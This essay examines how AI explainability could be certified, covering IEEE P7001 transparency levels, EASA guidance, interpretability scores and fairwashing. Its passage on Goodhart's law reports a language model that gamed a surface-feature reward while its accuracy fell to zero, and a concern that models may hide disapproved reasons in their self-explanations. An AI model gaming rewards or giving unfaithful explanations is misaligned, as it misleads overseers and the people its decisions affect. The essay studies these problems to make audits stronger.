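The draft rates transparency for each group on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level above 0 requires a property described in words, and the assessor decides only whether that property is demonstrably present. The working group chose five levels as a compromise, since more levels would have been finer but harder to tell apart. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of the time would usually have. The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, and some depended on research still under way.

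Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, worded for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A user manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs, with the date and time |
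| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function explains the robot's last action in text or speech | As level 2, but the log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | As level 3, but the log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, and the designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

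The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot that reaches level 4 must also meet the three below it. For users, a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual, because those levels are not cumulative. The draft does not define level 5 for users, but the IEEE Standards Association's summary of the published standard refers to five levels for every group, so a developer who wants to comply needs the published wording.

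The user scale resembles an account of understanding from the previous section. A robot at level 4 can answer questions such as what it would do if its owner fell down, and James Woodward thought a good explanation should let people answer questions of this sort. The assessor checks that the robot has this function, but not whether the owner can predict anything after using it.

### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

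The standard has two uses. In a system transparency assessment, an assessor works out which levels an existing system reaches. In a system transparency specification, a developer decides before or during design which levels the system should reach.

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the transparency assessment on RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that talks through a chatbot, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes and shuffles about like a baby. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for her, and that hackers might get into it. The bear also kept no log, so nobody could have investigated an accident properly. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the designers have since added a log.

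RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. Parents get a manual that covers the risks as well as the controls, and parents and children can use an interactive online guide. The bear reaches level 1 for the general public by announcing that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for each expert group. Certifiers can see that it meets the European safety standard for electric toys and can read how the designers validated it. Investigators have the new log, and lawyers can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

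This is a respectable result for a toy, and the assessor could reach it from documents and a short demonstration. It includes no explanation of any particular thing the bear did, because RoboTED has no "why" function. Nobody has to check whether a four-year-old who has seen the online guide still believes that the bear loves her, although that belief was one of the dangers that prompted the exercise.

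In the specification example, an imaginary company called nextVac wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. It plans to meet levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The company also has to justify not aiming for higher levels. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. It also chooses not to log the reasons for the robot's decisions, partly because the robot does not learn. Winfield and colleagues consider these justifications a benefit of the method, and they are right, because a reviewer can challenge a stated reason more easily than an unexplained omission.

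### What "compliant" means

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a decent user manual alone would be enough for a robot to comply.

The threshold is so low because the standard covers everything from music recommenders to self-driving cars, and the right amount of transparency depends on how much harm a system could do. Winfield and colleagues think the minimum might be adequate for a harmless system with a narrow use. They leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment of each system. The level for each group is also set independently, so a system with a high level for investigators need not have a high level for users.

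For the same reason, Winfield and colleagues warn that the statement "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading, because it would be true of both the robot with only a manual and one that reached the top level for every group. A correct description of compliance reports the levels for each group, as theirs does for RoboTED. A marketing department may still prefer the shorter statement, and a buyer who sees it should ask for the levels.

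Winfield and colleagues describe several difficulties in writing the standard. The working group sometimes could not foresee why a group would want transparency, and without knowing the purpose, it struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. Its members disagreed about whether a raw log is enough or whether the system should interpret the log for the reader, which could introduce errors. They asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does. Transparency can also conflict with privacy, since an explanation from RoboTED might reveal something about the child who owns it. Winfield and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, so a higher level could leave users worse off in at least one respect.

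They also concede that the standard gives no detailed advice on how to build any of these features, and that several of the higher levels called for techniques that were not ready in 2021, including the "why" and "what if" functions. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to either kind of question, so an assessor who checks only that an answer appears will pass many more systems. This makes it more important to check that the answers are true.

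Winfield and colleagues hoped that other committees would write more precise versions of the standard for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, and saw this as one sign of success. IEEE's page for the standard lists no other standards or active projects from the same working group.

### An illustration: the lender under IEEE 7001

The following assessment is invented and adapts the draft's wording for robots to software. The lender has the complicated model with twenty inputs. Its loan officers have a manual, a "why" button that shows the main reason for a refusal, and a form where they can change an applicant's figures and see the new score.

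| Group | Levels reached | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Users (the loan officers) | 1, 3 and 4 | The manual, the "why" button and the form for trying out changes |
| General public | 1 | The lender's website and application form state that a computer program scores applications |
| Certifiers | 1 | A technical specification and a report on how the lender tested the model |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A log, with times, of every application, every action by an officer and every score, from which staff can replay a case |
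| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | A certificate for the lender's quality management |

The lender reaches level 4 for users with almost no effort. Level 4 is hard for a robot, which would have to work out what it would do in a situation that has not happened, but a loan model only has to be run again with different numbers. An officer who knows nothing about how the model weighs debts can therefore find out what would happen if an applicant paid off half of hers.

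Whether the assessor awards level 3 depends on how she reads the standard. Suppose she tests the "why" button on the applicant who scored 540, and it displays "debts exceed half of income". The function is present, because an explanation appeared. If she also applies the definition of transparency, she has to check whether the explanation is honest. The officers' own form will show that the postcode lowered the score and the debts did not. She should then refuse level 3, which leaves the lender with levels 1 and 4 for users. A hurried assessor who checked only that the button worked would have awarded level 3, and both assessors could say that they had followed the draft.

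Because the levels are cumulative, the investigators' result would not change if the lender's log also stored the reason for every refusal, which belongs to level 4. The log would stay at level 2 as long as the lender used its own file format, because level 3 requires an open or industry standard.

The applicant benefits least from the assessment. She does not operate the model, so she probably belongs with the general public. At Level 1 for that group, she learns that a machine was involved, and at the next level she also learns about the data it collects. The higher levels for users come closer to what she wants, but they apply to the loan officer. The lender could claim compliance whether or not it put its what-if form online for applicants, but doing so would make her a user and let her discover the effect of her postcode herself.

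### Explanations for a pilot's task

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases its approach to explanation on the job the recipient has to do. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) sets out nineteen explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19.

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The company that applies for approval should list these groups, state what each needs explained and choose suitable methods. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output and monitor whether its inputs are still within the conditions it was designed for. It also needs to keep a record that lets an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and on an aircraft the memory that stores it has to survive a crash.

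The remaining objectives mostly concern the end user, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. For each output that bears on the user's task, the applicant should work out what needs explaining. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. It might cover the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor or the source of the data. Two pilots comparing weather information, for instance, need to know that they are using the same source.

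EASA also treats timing as part of the explanation. If a system can lower the undercarriage, it should tell the crew beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards because the pilot has no time to read it. The right amount of detail depends on the user's experience, the situation and how much the user trusts the system. IEEE's user scale, at least in its shortened form, does not cover timing, so a "why" function that answered during an emergency would count as much as one that waited.

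The need for explanation also changes with the level of automation:

- At level 1A, the system only sharpens what the user perceives, for example by improving a display of nearby traffic. EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient.
- At level 1B, it helps the user decide, perhaps by suggesting where to divert, and the user needs enough explanation to make that decision.
- At levels 2A and 2B, the system shares the work. A virtual co-pilot at level 2B has to explain itself well enough for the pilot to negotiate with it.
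- At level 3A, the system acts on its own, and someone on the ground who manages several aircraft needs enough information to override it.
- At level 3B, there is no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during the flight.

Engineers, authorities and investigators need explanations at every level. For them, the depth depends mainly on how serious a failure would be.

EASA's account of what an explanation is for is better than IEEE's, but it is harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test. EASA wants explanations in a "clear and unambiguous form", a phrase of the sort that ISO/IEC's drafting rules are meant to keep out of requirements. The objective on relevance could become a task requirement fairly easily. A tester would show pilots a mix of sound and faulty recommendations, with explanations, and count how many faulty ones they rejected. But the objective has no pass mark.

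EASA's guidance is weakest on whether the explanation is correct. EASA names five attributes of a good explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It suggests ways to comply with the objectives for the first four. On validity, the attribute closest to faithfulness, it says in a single sentence that the applicant should ensure it.

Issue 02 is guidance and was not meant to be definitive, but EASA is now developing rules that, under its terms of reference, are to be based on it. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal would connect this general framework to existing aviation rules.

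In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, that condition would exclude many of the neural networks that EASA's guidance is meant to help companies get approved. EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that its process for checking how a model learned may not reveal enough about the inner workings of a complex one. Its proposal limits the risk by initially capping how critical an AI system's function may be and by forbidding safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

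In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds level 3 automation and further techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that it also covers large language models and still separates explanations for users from explanations for engineers and investigators. At a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said in summary that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". This is sensible advice, but a certifier would still need someone to specify what level of explanation fits a given context.

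### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog*, the questionnaire that Autischer and colleagues used on the emotion-recognition system, leaves it to assessors to turn abstract quality standards into criteria for each application. They first rate how much could go wrong in each of the catalogue's six dimensions. They then gather documents, technical data and operating records, and use these to argue that the system meets the criteria.

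The ratings depend on the application. The Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* gives the example of fairness, which matters little in software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance but is crucial in software that assesses credit. An assessor of the credit software could reason similarly about transparency and require an explanation for every refused applicant. These criteria would suit the lender better than a general scale does, but two certificates based on the catalogue may then rest on quite different tests.

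The attempts on the emotion-recognition system don't show how well this works for transparency. The January 2026 self-certification by Autischer and colleagues covered only reliability and fairness, although the team rated other dimensions as equally risky. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) reports the team's earlier trial on the same system, which had the same focus. In that trial, the team found that the catalogue gave the evaluation a useful structure but could be cumbersome and slow, which may help to explain why four of the six dimensions have gone unexamined.

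The reliability results show how a documented score can hide a fault. The rebuilt version of the original model chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That looked tolerable on paper, but technical tests showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model barely preferred one emotion to another, and nobody could have learned this from the accuracy figure. Autischer and colleagues note that the catalogue relies mainly on documentation, and they recommend adding technical tests, advice that would also apply to a "why" button.

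The improved model reached 68% accuracy, above the minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. It met the criteria even though it correctly classified only 46% of faces of people aged 70 or over. The team recorded and accepted this as a known limitation, partly because older people were not the main audience for the system, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They write that other uses would require fixing the problem before certification. A transparency criterion would also depend on the use. Visitors to the installation might need to know little more than that a camera is reading their faces, but a clinic using the same model to assess patients would need to tell them much more.

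## What do numerical scores of interpretability measure?

A certifier who has to judge many systems would like a score that software can compute. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduced such scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Few of the scores came with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so a committee that writes "at least 95%" into a standard usually has to pick the figure itself.

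Numerical scores of interpretability are proxies and do not measure understanding itself. Four common kinds measure how often a surrogate model agrees with the original, how much the output changes when a tester removes the inputs an explanation names, how similar the explanations of similar cases are, and how long an explanation is. Each relies on assumptions that may be false for a particular model.

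### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write it as

fidelity = (1/|X|) × Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)]

Here X is the set of test cases, b is the model and c is the surrogate. The bracket equals 1 for each case where the two agree and 0 where they differ. A tester only has to run both on the same applications and count the matches.

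Suppose the lender's model refuses 60 of 1,000 applicants, and the tester compares three surrogates.

| Surrogate | Refusals reproduced | Approvals reproduced | Fidelity on everyone | Fidelity on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 of 60 | 940 of 940 | 94% | 0% |
| Decision tree | 54 of 60 | 874 of 940 | 92.8% | 90% |
| Refuses everyone | 60 of 60 | 0 of 940 | 6% | 100% |

A standard that required 94% overall fidelity would pass the surrogate that cannot explain any refusals and fail the decision tree. Measuring fidelity only on refusals would reverse those results, but it would also give a perfect score to a surrogate that refuses everyone. Only the tree would pass a standard that required, say, 85% on refusals and 85% on approvals.

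A tree's fidelity score also depends on which applicants are used to test it. If the lender adds 1,000 wealthy customers from a marketing campaign, and both the model and the tree approve all of them, the tree's fidelity rises from 92.8% to 96.4% even though the tree is the same. Testing only the difficult cases, such as applicants who scored between 580 and 620, would probably produce a much lower figure.

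*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) requires a surrogate to match the model on every recorded case. It borrows this strict threshold from a philosophy of science in which an acceptable theory must fit every observation. The tree's 72 mismatches would rule it out until the developer revised it, and any new mismatch would require another revision. The committee would not have to pick a percentage, but a tree that fits every case may grow too large for anyone to read.

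Even perfect agreement would not show that the surrogate and the model reach their predictions in the same way, and Müller and colleagues do not claim that it would. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined this question for language models, where researchers sometimes study an open model in place of a closed one. It found that agreement between two models' predictions did not imply that the same parts of the input influenced both.

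### Deletion and insertion tests

Testers can check a feature attribution by removing the inputs it ranks highest. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes the usual procedure. The tester blanks out the few pixels ranked most important, records the model's confidence in its original answer, and repeats with the next few until the picture is empty. The deletion score is the area under the resulting confidence curve. If the model relies on the top-ranked pixels, its confidence drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

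The auditor who checked the debt letter used a simple version of the deletion test on the loan model to find that the applicant's postcode had lowered her score and her debts had not. An explanation that put the postcode first would do well on this test and the debt letter would do badly, so the test can detect an unfaithful letter.

The tester must choose a replacement for each removed input. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that the early image tests used black or an average colour. A loan application has no equivalent of a black pixel. If the tester replaces income with zero but leaves a large mortgage unchanged, the altered application resembles no applicant in the records, and the model's score for it may mean very little. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that removing an input may change nothing if another input carries the same information.

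Because of this overlap between inputs, deletion and insertion can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might start each applicant at 650 and subtract a single 70 points for missed payments, a court judgment for debt, or both. It might subtract another 15 for less than a year in the current job. An applicant with all three problems would score 565, below the pass mark of 600.

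| Explanation | Score after removing the named problem | Score if she had only the named problem |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed payments" | 565 | 580 |
| "You are new in your job" | 580 | 635 |

The new job ranks higher on the deletion test because removing it raises the score by 15, while removing the missed payments does nothing. The missed payments rank higher on the insertion test because they are enough for a refusal by themselves.

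Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three well-known faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the tester deletes the named inputs, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those inputs. The third, infidelity, compares predicted changes with observed ones:

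infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The tester changes the input x by an amount I. According to the attribution φ, the model's score s should change by φ·I. The tester squares the difference between this prediction and the actual change. If an attribution implies that two missed payments lowered the score by 30 points, but removing them raises it by only 10, the squared error is (30 − 10)² = 400.

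Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these scores is the one correct measure of faithfulness. The words "you missed payments" could mean that missed payments were enough for a refusal, or that the lender would have treated her better without them. Each score tests a different claim, so a committee has to decide what the words in a refusal letter mean before choosing a score. The argument is persuasive, and it explains why years of work on better scores have not produced a single best one.

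Until a committee chooses a test, a developer can pick the one that suits its tool. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that making one method's maps sharper improved its deletion score but worsened its insertion score. Other tests are too easy for certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a score based on whether the attributions add up to the difference between two outputs, which some methods guarantee by design. If an applicant scores 60 points below average, any set of attributions that adds up to minus 60 would pass, even one that attributes the low score to her steady job.

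### Stability and size

To measure stability, a tester makes small changes to an application and checks how much the explanation changes. One common formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and reports the largest result among nearby cases, so a lower score means a more stable explanation. If an extra £10 of income changes the main reason from "missed payments" to "length of employment", the applicant has grounds to distrust both explanations.

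Scoring explanations on stability assumes that the model treats similar cases alike. If a lender's model penalises debts only when they exceed half of income, applicants at 49% and 51% ought to get different explanations, and a faithful tool will score lower for giving them. A tool that tells every rejected applicant "Your application does not meet our lending criteria" is perfectly stable because its explanation never changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) offers a more thorough test, with four requirements for explanations under small, ordinary changes and a benchmark that covers images, time series and tables. A tester would still need to check separately whether a stable explanation is true.

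Size is the easiest property to score. The tester counts the inputs an explanation names, the rules in a list or the branches of a tree. A developer can also build the count into training, as Aïvodji and colleagues did in 2019 with rule lists, by minimising

error rate + λK

where K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ at 0.01, one of the values they used, a further rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of cases. For the lender, that is more than ten applicants in 1,000. A rule that accounted for eight unusual refusals would disappear, and those eight people would get an explanation that does not fit them.

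Anyone who treats a low count as a sign of interpretability also assumes that shorter explanations are clearer and that each item means something to the reader. Dembinsky and colleagues accept size as a useful proxy, but say that it cannot replace asking people whether an explanation helps them.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Some explanation methods produce convincing results that depend little on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that mark the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the learned weights of trained neural networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look quite different from the trained network's.

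Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the first test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however much of the network the team had destroyed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. In a second test, the team shuffled the labels randomly and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits' shapes.

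A third method, Integrated Gradients, did well or badly depending on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation. But when the team took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the similarity vanished almost immediately.

Later research qualified that early warning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. But *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) recounts experiments from 2024 in which researchers planted known shapes in images. Current methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and edge detectors sometimes did better.

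### The disagreement problem

A lender can run several explanation methods on the same loan refusal and get different reasons. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. It also compares six methods on four datasets. Its simplest measure, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. Two lists of five inputs with three in common score 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared input only if it has the same rank in both lists.

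For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and an estimator of Shapley values shared about 95% of their top regions, but the rankings from two gradient-based methods were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. One dataset, much like the lender's, covered 1,000 German loan applicants and had twenty inputs. The methods disagreed more on it than on criminal records with seven inputs.

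Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know which to choose. When methods disagree, a lender with six tools can choose the most convenient reason for a decision. The disagreement does not prove that all but one of the methods are wrong, because they may measure different things.

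Recent work has found that the scores meant to settle these disputes also disagree with one another. *DocXEval* (2026) used several faithfulness scores to rank explanation methods for AI that reads documents. One score correlated moderately with some of the others (about 0.5 to 0.65), and two had no correlation with the rest. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) shows that a score can also depend on a setting within the test, such as the share of top-ranked pixels that counts as the explanation. For some scores, no range of settings gave stable results for all four methods it examined. If a standard specifies a score but not its settings, the developer therefore has some choice over the result.

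An attribution with a good faithfulness score may also mislead readers about how an input relates to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts loan repayment from each applicant's income before tax and local tax rate. The tax rate may be unrelated to repayment, but the model can use it to work out take-home pay, which is related. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. An attribution will give the tax rate some importance, and *Feature salience* (2026) points out that doing so improves its score on deletion tests. The attribution is correct about the model, but anyone who took it to mean that local taxes cause defaults would be misled. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a model may give weight to a protected characteristic only to remove its influence from other inputs, so a regulator who saw a high importance for sex could not conclude from that alone that the model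 discriminates.

### Making an unfair model look fair

A high-fidelity surrogate can hide what an auditor is looking for. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The researchers then found a short rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A company could present that list as an honest summary of its model.

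Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise on four datasets, including one on credit card customers in Taiwan. They could always find a surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness, and its fidelity was still above 90% on three datasets and above 81% on the fourth. These surrogates worked about as well on people who were not in the data used to build them, and even on other models. The team concluded that an auditor could hardly detect the manipulation from fidelity alone.

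A higher threshold would not help the lender's applicants much. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are women, and the model refuses 40 women and 20 men. A surrogate that copies every decision except 20 of the refusals of women agrees with the model 98% of the time, but it refuses men and women equally often. Breaking the result down by group reveals more, because the surrogate reproduces all the refusals of men but only half the refusals of women.

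*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls this kind of comparison a useful warning sign. It also cautions that any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others, and that no check can rule out manipulation in general.

Feature attributions can also be manipulated. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could make LIME and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, report harmless reasons for a discriminatory model's decisions. The review also covers later proofs that a company can mislead an auditor who sees all the model's decisions but relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. An auditor should therefore insist on access to the deployed model as well as the developer's account of it.

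### Goodhart's law

A score can lose its value even when the developers trying to raise it are honest. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before certification, high fidelity might be a sign of a careful developer. Once a certificate depends on 95% fidelity, the lender's staff will try different surrogates, populations and settings until one reaches 95%, and the figure will be weaker evidence of their care.

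Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when this does real damage. They treat a score M as the sum of the true goal G and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If quality and the error in the score are independent and both follow bell curves, selecting for higher scores still selects for higher quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. With a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for the error, each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of 0.8 points in quality. The score becomes less useful for telling the top systems apart, however, because its correlation with quality among them falls towards zero.

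They also give an example in which huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and tend to be largest where quality is lowest. In this example, expected quality falls towards zero as the score rises. Ordinary measurement noise looks more like the benign case. A surrogate that approves everyone looks more like the harmful one, because it gets a high score by leaving out what makes the task difficult. A committee therefore has more reason to worry about a few easy ways to game the score than about imprecision in it.

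Training a language model to raise a score can make its answers worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features of its answers. Early in training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell. Accuracy eventually dropped on all 16 types of task and reached zero on nine of them. The researchers had a second score meant to reveal this kind of failure, but it was too similar to the reward. It ended up near its maximum of 1 for nearly every answer, and almost all of those answers were wrong.

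Interpretability scores can become targets in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that different explanation methods would agree about them. This may be useful, but agreement between the methods is then no longer independent evidence that they are right. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a faithfulness score as a training reward, and warns that high scores do not guarantee good explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises the worse possibility that a model learns to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

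### Can better testing rescue the scores?

Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary scores and comparing each with a naive baseline. A baseline would have shown the lender's certifier that an uninformative surrogate also scores 94%. Extra scores help only if they fail in different ways. *DocXEval* found that versions of the same score that removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the input mostly agreed with one another, so reporting all three would add little. Setting a separate minimum for each score is safer than averaging them, because in an average a high score for brevity could offset a low one for faithfulness.

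Secret test cases would stop a developer from tuning a surrogate to the certifier's sample. They would not have stopped the manipulation that Aïvodji and colleagues studied, because those surrogates also worked on new people. Keeping the metric secret is harder to justify. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that people can game a published metric more easily, but argues that outsiders need to know a system's metrics to understand how it works. Developers also need to know what a standard requires. A certifier could publish the metric and keep the test cases secret, as exam boards do with the syllabus and the questions.

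If the reviewer chooses the score, the developer can't pick a flattering one, but the reviewer then needs good reasons for the choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for finding the main reasons an applicant was refused. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide up the difference. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the profile should be close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know why she fell short. The bank's researchers allow this, but their own example uses a much stronger profile.

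Dividing credit among the factors is harder. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the credit checks. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would cut the risk by 4. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not claim to have a rule for such cases, so two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree.

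*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) suggests at least making such choices visible. Its template has fields for a score's assumptions, the evidence that it works and the conditions under which it is known to fail. A buyer could then see that a certificate relied on overall fidelity in a population where refusals are rare, though this disclosure would not make a bad score any better.

The most direct remedy is to test explanation tools on models whose reasons are known. A certifier could alter the lender's records so that postcode alone decides who gets a loan, have the developer train a model on them, and check whether the tool identifies postcode as the reason. Dembinsky and colleagues found that tests with known answers were the most common kind, with 119 sources. Some use human experts' reasons as the answers, which rewards explanations for sounding plausible. Planting a reason in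 the data, as in the postcode example, avoids that problem if the certifier confirms that the model learned it. But this shows only that the tool can work on a model built for the test. The deployed model may be more complicated, so the certifier still has to rerun that model on real loan applications.

A supporter of scores could reply, with some justification, that a standard only needs a measure good enough to keep out the worst systems. Adebayo and colleagues argued that a tester can safely reject a method whose results stay the same when they should change, and doing so requires no theory of what understanding is. A modest pass mark also puts less pressure on developers than a ranking, because they gain nothing by scoring far above it.

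The argument works only if the systems with the lowest scores are the worst. With the lender's surrogates, a threshold of 94% kept the uninformative one and rejected the useful one, which is worse than having no threshold. A committee can guard against this with little effort by trying a proposed test on explanations it knows are worthless, such as a surrogate that approves everyone, a random ranking of inputs, or the same sentence for every applicant. If any of them passes, the committee should change the test before debating the percentage.

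## Do people understand a system better when its explanations score well?

Automated scores measure properties of an explanation, such as brevity, stability and faithfulness, but not whether people understand it. An applicant may still misread a refusal letter that scores well on all three. To find out whether people understand the letter, a tester has to give it to them and see what they can do with it.

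Researchers mostly use four tasks to test explanations, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another. In forward simulation, people read an explanation and predict the model's output for a new case. In a "what if" task, like the one described earlier, people predict the output for altered versions of a case or say what would reverse the output. In an error-detection task, the model makes a mistake and the tester counts how many people notice. In a decision task, people make decisions with the model's help, and the tester compares their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation.

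### Three tiers of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three tiers according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Tier | Example for the lender | Cost | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users, real task | Loan officers decide on applications with the explanations in front of them | Highest, because it takes up the time of trained staff | Strongest, because it tests what the system is for |
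| Human-grounded: people, simplified task | Members of the public predict the model's decisions on altered applications | Lower, because almost anyone can take part | Good, if the simple task keeps the essentials of the real one |
| Functionally grounded: no people | Software computes fidelity or counts rules | Lowest | Depends on whether earlier experiments linked the score to human understanding |

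Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the third tier was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or score being used. Size has some experimental support. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 1,000 people calculated a model's output by hand, then repeated the calculation for an altered input. Their accuracy fell as the number of steps in the calculation rose. Researchers have much less evidence that a better faithfulness score helps anyone.

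### Does a more correct explanation help?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 200 people to predict whether an AI would label each of a series of wavy lines A or B. The AI labelled a line A if it had a peak at a certain place and B if it had a dip there. The place changed from line to line, and the lines had many other peaks and dips, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band that marked the part that mattered. For some participants the band was exactly right. For others the researchers shifted it sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

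| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, but dropping from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The experiment was too small to show whether 85% was worse than 100%. If a committee raised its threshold from 55% to 70% on a similar scale, it would make the developer's work harder without helping users.

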